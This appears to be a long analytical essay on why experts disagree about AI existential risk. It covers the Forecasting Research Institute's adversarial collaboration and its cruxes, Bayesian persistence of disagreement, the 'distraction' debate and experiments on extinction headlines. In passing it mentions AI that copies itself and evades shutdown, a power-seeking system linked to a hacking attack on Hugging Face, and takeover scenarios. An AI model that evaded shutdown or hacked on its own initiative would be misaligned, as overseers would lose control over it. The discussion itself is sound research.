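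It is hard to measure how much these incentives distort the estimates, and having a motive to give an estimate doesn't make it wrong. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed only slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), whereas the gap should be much larger if money were decisive. The industry group had only about 14 members, so even that difference may be chance. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could not gain fame or funding from their anonymised answers, and they still disagreed widely. Incentives probably affect what people read and whom they trust more than what they write in a questionnaire.

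### Two months of organised argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what disagreement remained once both sides understood each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. A journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), followed.

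The institute recruited 11 sceptics from its 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. It also recruited 11 worried participants, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute expected this second group to put the chance above 10%. Because it chose participants for their differing estimates, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts in general are.

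The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, while the worried participants spent 31. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, during which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk and questioned outside experts.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not normally count.

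| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they had learned from the news, not from the sceptics. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a kind of takeover that the definition of catastrophe excluded.

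Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to agreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, both groups described their opponents' case much as the opponents did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But more explanation would probably not have closed a gap this large.

This lack of movement is not unusual for such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. At least some of those scholars had run new studies together, while the AI participants mostly had only each other's arguments to consider.

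### The strongest cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidates and chose 33 for quick forecasts, nearly all about events by 2030. Each participant estimated how likely the event was, and then how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The table gives the median answers to some of the most informative questions. For comparison, the initial medians were 25% and 0.1%.

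| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: worried | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: worried | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
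| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

The first question did most to bring the two sides together. It asks whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a pair of participants whose estimates of catastrophe were 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find these abilities, the two expect to be about 30.3 points apart. If evaluators don't, they expect to be 19.2 points apart. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22% chance of such a finding, so the expected gap is

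0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is only about one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement. Proof of dangerous abilities would push this pair further apart, and they would move closer only if the years passed without such proof.

The worried group's median would stay at 25% after such a finding because its members interpreted it differently. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving early. Others thought it would be reassuring, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time and governments might respond.

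Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would be expected to *widen* the gap. Most sceptics said a change of mind among the researchers would not affect them at all, so only the worried group would move, and it expects the researchers to remain worried. For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people who already share their outlook would change their minds. Participants may have reasoned that people whose judgement they trust would probably have a good reason for becoming more or less worried.

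These conditional forecasts are unstable. For one question, the worried participants estimated the risk after two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Their median estimate was 37% when they had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had about an hour. A few also changed their estimates substantially because of news about AI policy, although the group had mostly said that particular policies would make little difference. The 5% figure is best read as a sign that no single question would settle the matter.

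### What has happened since 2023

The crux that has resolved most clearly is one of the least useful, because it was never likely to bring the two sides together. The organisers asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics put the chance at 20% and the worried group at 10%. By late 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, one of the most striking advances in AI since the project, so on any ordinary reading the answer is yes. The median worried participant had expected to put the risk at 20% if this happened and about 24% if it didn't. For the median sceptic, the figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

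A question about AI's forecasting skill may also have been answered, since a model matched superforecasters on one test in July 2026. The median sceptic expected that answer to raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive systems after it sought power, which could include hacking on its own initiative. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 appears to meet that part of the definition. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its work, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as disabling the system. If it does, the gap between the two groups would grow, with a median of 30% for the worried group and 0.2% for the sceptics.

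The strongest crux remains open until the end of 2030. METR does not appear to have found all three abilities in any model, and in its autumn reviews it rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low. There is also little sign yet that alignment researchers are halving their estimates. Christiano and Nanda, two of the five named in the question, both gave public warnings in September 2026.

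Nobody seems to have published newer forecasts from the 22 participants, so it is unknown whether the events of 2026 have changed their views. Some people outside that group, including Gowers, have changed their minds, but they may be exceptions. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported the first repeat of a question from the original wave of its expert panel. If it also repeats questions about catastrophe, the results will show whether people's views of the risk are changing.

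### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. At one participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

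| When a bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Over the whole period, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

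The sceptics expected such a long delay after AI matches people at most mental work because they thought some important tasks might still need humans, robots might lag behind software, and society might decide not to use the most powerful systems. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, while the worried group gave 4%.

The agreement comes partly from combining very different disasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100, the worried group gave 32% and the sceptics 1%, so the gap is not just about whether a few people would survive in remote places. Some sceptics still considered 1% a high risk, and one thought it called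 for the same policy response as 25%.

### Different starting assumptions

Both sides want humanity to survive, and they seem to disagree more about causes and predictions than about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the claims at the root of each disagreement. About 40% of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, 19% were about present or past facts, and 11% were about values.

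LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as something its makers can shape, while pessimists see a process that its makers cannot fully predict. This closely resembles Field's division between tools and agents.

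The method may undercount disputes about values, because speakers often leave their values unstated and the models may not infer all of them. Podcast guests are also a small and unusual group. Still, the FRI project used a very different method and also pointed to expectations about AI more than to moral conflict.

Those expectations depend on people's starting assumptions. The sceptics in the FRI project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. In their view, extinction would require many things to go wrong, so they wanted strong evidence before believing in it. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They found it more surprising to claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, because many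 things would have to go right. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, which the worried group was more willing to rely on.

Bayes' rule shows why such differences can survive a great deal of shared evidence. It says that a person's new odds should equal her old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. A sceptic at 0.12% has odds of about 0.0012. A worried person at 20% has odds of 0.25, which are about 208 times as high. Suppose both see alarming evidence with a strength of ten:

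- The sceptic's odds rise to 0.012, or a probability of 1.2%.
- The worried person's odds rise to 2.5, or a probability of 71%.

Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. Equally strong reassuring evidence would bring them closer together, at 0.012% and 2.4%. In either case, the worried person's odds are still 208 times the sceptic's. The sceptic would need evidence with a strength of 208 to reach the worried person's starting estimate of 20%. If METR found all three dangerous abilities, that evidence would have a strength of about ten for the median sceptic.

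*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who begin with identical probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. The assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice, and it clearly doesn't hold for the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, neither of which fully trusted the other's reasoning. Track records don't show whose starting point is better, since the institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the short-range questions in its 2022 tournament.

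Under Bayes' rule, opinions converge only if people agree on what the evidence means, and often they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues asked all 22 participants how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in one year before 2070, far faster than it ever has. Ten said this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as proof that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

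## The distraction argument, premise by premise

Somebody can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and still think that talking about it does more harm than good. The distraction argument is about the effects of the talk, so people can assess most of it without first agreeing on a probability. At its strongest, it runs as follows:

1. Journalists, voters and governments have limited attention and political effort to give to AI.
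2. Talk of existential risk takes a large share of both.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention and action than they would otherwise have had.
4. The resulting loss outweighs any gain in safety.

If all four premises are true, people should talk less about existential risk, or at least talk about it differently.

### Who makes the argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, among other research. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They said the letter addressed none of the harms already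 under way, and named worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. That was not quite fair, since the letter proposed watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which they welcomed. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

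That June, *Nature*'s *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk encourages nations to race for powerful AI, which benefits technology companies. It also said such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while leaving out other communities. Only the second argument is directly about who gets attention. The editors wanted the coming UK summit on AI to include people who study AI's harms and people at risk of suffering them. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes this passage disapprovingly.

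More recent versions of the argument put more weight on law and corporate power. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes that attention, resources and even regulation increasingly favour a theoretical danger over actual suffering, such as that of warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by an algorithm. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) credits Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, with the view that the takeover story diverts regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. In September 2026 Shendruk called extinction talk "an existential distraction". One of the directors of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, used a panel in October to steer the conversation away from "abstract risk", according to a list of the institute's media appearances headed by *The AI Safety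 Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026).

### What is said to be neglected

One recent dispute over biased decisions involves hiring software. In May 2025 a US federal judge allowed job applicants aged 40 and over to sue the software company Workday as a group. The man who brought the case says employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates, which is hard for outsiders to show.

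Researchers can measure bias when they have the data. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

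On harm to workers, Katie Wells of the AI Now Institute has studied apps through which hospitals hire nurses as independent contractors, one shift at a time. For the 2024 report "Uber for Nursing", she and a colleague interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants. On some apps, workers bid for a shift, and the one who will accept the lowest pay gets it. So few interviews can show how the system works, but not how many nurses it affects.

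Whether AI will also reduce the total number of jobs is less clear. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth.

The example of market concentration comes from Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2023 statement and works with small companies that build language tools for Ethiopia and Ghana. When Meta announced a single model that could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told such companies to close because "Facebook has solved it". Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, adds that people at OpenAI and elsewhere warned the companies that they would soon be out of business and would do better to sell their data. This is a campaigner's account of what the companies told her, and it gives no figures for the investment they lost. But it illustrates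 how a large firm's announcement could weaken its rivals before any customer has compared the products.

These cases show that present harms deserve attention, which few people on either side deny, but not that talk of extinction caused anyone to neglect those harms. According to Gebru, the small language companies suffered because people overestimated what a large model could already do.

### Three different claims

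Critics often combine the distraction argument with three other claims.

One premise of the distraction argument is that the long-term risk is unreal. The computer scientist Cal Newport holds this view in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, but he still worries about the near future, in which he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Another premise is that talk of doom advertises AI companies' products. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives the example of a story in GPT-4's system card, a document in which a company describes a model's training and failures. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce the model's behaviour. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that a frightening one may be the best advertising.

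The third claim is that talk of existential risk shifts blame from companies to machines. Gebru and colleagues object to language that treats AI as an agent, because accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

Each of the four claims could be true while the other three are false:

| Claim | A situation in which only this claim is true |
|---|---|
| Talk of existential risk takes attention from present harms | The danger is real, the people warning of it have nothing to sell, and courts hold companies responsible. But parliament has time for only one AI law and uses it on catastrophes. |
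| The long-term risk is unreal | AI could never cause a catastrophe. A few people fear one, but nobody listens to them. |
| Doom talk advertises the product | The danger is real, and warnings about it win a company customers. Regulators go on tackling discrimination as before and hold the company responsible for its products. |
| Doom talk shifts blame to machines | The danger is real. After an accident, the public blames a "rogue AI" and the company escapes punishment. Its sales fall, and other harms get as much attention as ever. |

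The claims therefore need different evidence. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak openly about existential risk, so he probably wasn't advertising the company's products. But a sincere warning can distract people as much as a cynical one. Newport thinks sincere belief in futurist ideas explains much of the AI companies' irresponsible behaviour, so he accepts one of the claims but gives less weight to another.

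The claim that the risk is unreal does matter to the fourth premise. If there were no danger, talking about it could not improve safety, so even a small distraction would be a net loss.

### Whether attention is fixed

Some of the disputed resources are fixed, at least for a while. A parliament has only so many days for debate, and a regulator can't double its staff in a month. Public interest can grow much faster. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 80 of them on present harms. A dramatic warning then raises the total to 200, with 110 on present harms and 90 on extinction. The share on present harms falls from 80% to 55%, but readers see 30 more articles about them.

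In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and that because existential risk is so broad, discussing it leads people to consider many other dangers too. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone concerned about bias may want developers to remove prejudiced text from the training data, which someone concerned about a takeover may consider pointless.

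A critic can reply that each issue's share of attention matters even when total attention grows, because politicians often act only on whatever is at the top of the agenda. The first premise is therefore more plausible for legislation than for news coverage. For example, a committee dropping an inquiry into hiring software to make room for one on catastrophic risk would be good evidence for it.

### How large a share existential risk takes

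In early September 2026 the share was large. Axios described an "online panic" as millions of people discovered that researchers calculate the odds of extinction. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained of another doomsday post that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. The share may also be out of proportion to what researchers believe. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, contrasts years of alarming headlines with a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which suggests that most are not especially worried about existential threat.

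A few weeks of headlines are weak evidence about a whole year, so testing the second premise requires counting articles over a longer period. It also requires deciding which articles belong in each category. An article about the attack on Hugging Face could count as coverage of near-term harm or of loss of control, because Newport treats the attack as an example of the near-term harm we should fear, while Bengio called incidents of this kind a preview of losing control.

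Laws are just as hard to classify. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan admits that the order mentioned civil rights and labour, but says it placed its most forceful duties on the developers of very large models. Both descriptions can be accurate. A list of the topics in a law isn't enough to classify it, because its effect depends on which duties bind companies and whether anyone enforces them.

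### What would have happened otherwise

The third premise is the core of the argument and the hardest to test, because testing it means comparing the present with a world in which people talked less about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues examine it most closely. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter provoked the 2023 statement.) As they reconstruct the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects that together draw attention away from present harms. They ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

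- **More hype and investment.** Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear.
- **Executives who dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation.** Executives had the same influence in the tobacco and energy industries, where they normally played down the dangers. Their power probably comes from their companies' resources.
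- **Companies that steer discussion towards the future.** In 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be odd behaviour for a company that wanted people to dwell on them.
- **Politicians who focus on future AI.** In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

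These examples refute the claim that extinction talk has pushed everything else aside. They are weaker evidence against the claim that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would, since Newsom might have signed more bills if catastrophe had not been on the agenda. Google also had a strong commercial reason to fix images that embarrassed it worldwide, but an applicant rejected by a hiring program can rarely embarrass a company that way.

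The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest kind of distraction. A committee that spends a week on superintelligence has less time for nurses' pay, whether or not any company gains investment or influence. Refuting all four effects would not rule this out. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction may happen but doubt that it is significant.

They also cite evidence from 2023 that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of existential risk increased. That is evidence against a large distraction effect, but interest might have grown faster without that talk. Comparisons would provide better evidence. Researchers can show randomly chosen people stories about extinction and then measure their concern about present harms, as a team in Zurich has done, or compare similar legislatures, only some of which took up existential risk.

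### Weighing the loss against the gain

Even if present harms lose attention, the loss might be worth it. The philosopher Huw Price writes in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk near 1 in 100. Price argues that, with eight billion lives at stake, anyone who wants to set aside the danger from AI needs an exceptionally strong case, and that *Nature*'s editors did not have one.

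Price's rule is a good answer to people who would ignore existential risk altogether, but a weaker one to the distraction argument, whose conclusion is only that the subject should get a smaller share of attention. A critic could want specialists to keep studying catastrophe while newspapers write about it less. We can't use the rule to work out how much news coverage a danger deserves, or whether coverage makes anyone safer.

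It can also be reconciled with Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, although the two seem to clash. Talking about a risk restricts nobody, so it would be consistent to follow Price in deciding what to discuss and investigate, and Narayanan and Kapoor in deciding what to ban.

To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose a year of headlines about extinction delays a rule that would have saved 1,000 lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the headlines would save as many lives in expectation if they lowered the probability of extinction by just one in 8.2 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction, even if the reduction looks easy to achieve. If the headlines encourage an arms race, as *Nature* warns they might, they could increase the risk.

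Counting lives also leaves out fairness. Gebru and colleagues list people whom AI already harms, including migrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs, and artists whose work companies have taken without payment. These people seldom decide which dangers governments discuss. An advocate of the distraction argument may think these people's claims come first even if prioritising existential risk would save more lives in expectation. Forecasts can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what people owe one another.

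Some critics question whether the risk is urgent. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that global priorities must be urgent as well as important. According to the paper, if the industry leaders who signed a statement on extinction that May believed that current systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. If they didn't believe this, the paper argues, the threat was less pressing than war or climate change. This second claim overlooks dangers that are distant but take a long time to prepare for. Hubinger and others also now talk about the coming decade, which makes the threat more urgent if they are right, but makes it harder to explain why their companies carry on.

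### Shared causes and remedies

If the same measures reduced both kinds of harm, attention to either would help with both. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that fixing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. The two camps' demands also overlap somewhat. The 2023 statement calls for companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do. An inspector looking for dangerous behaviour would want the same disclosures. An AI Now researcher blames AI's rogue behaviour on companies that skipped standard cybersecurity, and adopting those protections would reduce both present and future harms.

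The overlap is only partial, though, since testing a hiring program for bias does nothing to keep an agent inside its sandbox. Some critics still think catastrophe needs no special work, because AI is dangerous only in combination with ordinary human failings such as greed and carelessness, which we have good reason to tackle anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study catastrophes to learn which failings matter most. And if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is true but gives no guidance on what to do.

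Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms can themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Most accounts of AI catastrophe describe what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive risk, a sudden event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk instead builds up from smaller harms that weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until a shock that people could once have handled causes an irreversible collapse.

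Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fakes have made news impossible to trust, surveillance has silenced dissent, and criminals can break into ordinary household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Such a collapse would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, but it requires neither superintelligence nor a single system that has escaped human control.

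Kasirzadeh considers the objection that a collapse need not be permanent, since civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's future. The reply is that today's world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid did. But the world recovered from Covid, and the connections that spread a crisis can also carry help. Interconnection better explains why a collapse might be worldwide than why the survivors could never rebuild.

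Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and proposes a network of bodies that would watch particular sectors and share warning signs, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. International control of the most advanced AI would continue alongside this network. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the dangerous thresholds lie and leaves the probabilities to later research, so the likelihood of this possible accumulative route to catastrophe is still unknown.

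If Kasirzadeh is right, neglecting present harms increases existential risk, so people who fear catastrophe have their own reason to address those harms. But Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased hiring program can wreck somebody's career without weakening civilisation. Its victims still deserve a remedy, so their advocates would be unwise to rest the whole case on accumulation.

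### The opposite accusation

Some people who fear catastrophe make the reverse complaint, that attention to present harms distracts from the risk of extinction. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) is a contributor's answer to a survey about how people could become more resilient in the age of AI. The contributor objected that the questions seemed to assume humans would still exist, and argued that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

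That goes too far. A patient who gets the right treatment this year is better off whatever happens in 2040. Extinction would end the benefits of fairer hospitals and courts, but it would not undo the good they had already done. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% also thinks there is a 90% chance that people will survive to enjoy those benefits.

The reversed argument, that work on present harms distracts from existential risk, has the same four premises and needs the same kinds of evidence. Its supporters would have to show that work on bias or wages takes a large share of some fixed resource, that work on catastrophic risk gets less as a result, and that this loss outweighs the good done for people alive now. Anyone who answers complaints about extinction talk by saying that attention can expand cannot consistently treat it as fixed when the subject is bias.

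## Does talk of extinction lower concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran experiments with 10,800 people to test part of the distraction argument's third premise, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Their study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), is the best evidence so far on how warnings about extinction affect the public.

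### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and opening lines from news stories about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all have the same tone. Three groups of participants each read five headlines, which covered AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none.

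Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiment three times in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples by sex and political ideology.

The experiments used three main questions about each kind of outcome:

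- **Capability:** how likely is AI to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it?
- **Likelihood:** how likely is the problem to occur within ten years?
- **Impact:** how significant would the effect be if it did occur?

The first study used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that it might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second study and used all three questions in the third.

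As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. That is about the same as one reader in four moving up a point. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Question about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
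| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

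Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the first is clearly larger than chance would explain. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more willing to believe that AI can cause ordinary harm. Every group in the third study, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the conventional threshold, but is practically the same evidence as 0.049. A fall is also psychologically plausible, because an unfair hiring program may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the larger third study found a small rise on the same question, and the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. This may be because half the participants in the second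 study were British, or because each of them rated only one statement about present harms, while participants in the third study rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten.

The third study's p-values also give a rough upper limit on the distraction. A true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point questions would be hard to reconcile with them. So the experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't substantially reduce concern about present harms. The paper's title is a little too confident, given the mixed results on impact. The text is more cautious, reporting no "consistent evidence" of a systematic distraction.

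### What five headlines cannot test

The participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately. The distraction argument is mostly about the effects of years of such coverage, which might gradually reduce concern about present harms or make readers tired of the whole subject. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments compared people who had seen a lot of this coverage with people who had seen slightly more.

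The comparison with a group that read nothing also doesn't account for limited space in newspapers, where a story about extinction may replace one about hiring software. To measure the effect of that replacement, we would need to compare readers of extinction headlines with readers of headlines about immediate harms. The experiments included both groups, but the reported changes appear to be relative to the control group.

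Rating scales also don't force anyone to choose. A participant can give both extinction and misinformation nine out of ten, whereas a committee with time for only one issue has to pick. The ratings of impact suggest that participants didn't compare the two kinds of risk very carefully. On average, they thought existential risks and present harms would have about equally significant effects if they occurred, even though one category includes the destruction of humanity. Some may have rated ordinary harms so high that the scale left little room for anything worse. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the outcomes in the first two studies, which comes closer to a real trade-off, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

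People's survey answers may also differ from their behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to real behaviour, but they don't discuss in the article how many signed. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, since people could sign out of concern about either extinction or present harms.

Finally, the participants were members of the public, so the Zurich results don't show how editors, legislators or funders would respond to warnings about extinction. Editors decide which stories to run, legislators decide which bills to debate, and funders decide which researchers to pay. Any of them could neglect present harms even if public concern stayed the same. An experiment on editors might have half of them read a warning about extinction, then offer all of them a choice between a story on biased software and one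 on a new AI product.

### What researchers name as their greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, run from University College London. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. At first, this seems to show a split between one very large camp and one tiny one, as we might expect if extinction and present harms competed for researchers' concern.

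Respondents answered the question in their own words. Karanam did most of the coding, reading the 3,718 answers and sorting them into categories by hand. The table shows some of those categories.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
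| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3%, well below malicious use. But it was nearly as common as bias (4.5%) and the concentration of power, two of the present harms that talk of extinction is said to draw attention away from. The 3% doesn't show that researchers don't care about extinction, any more than the 4.5% shows that they don't care about bias.

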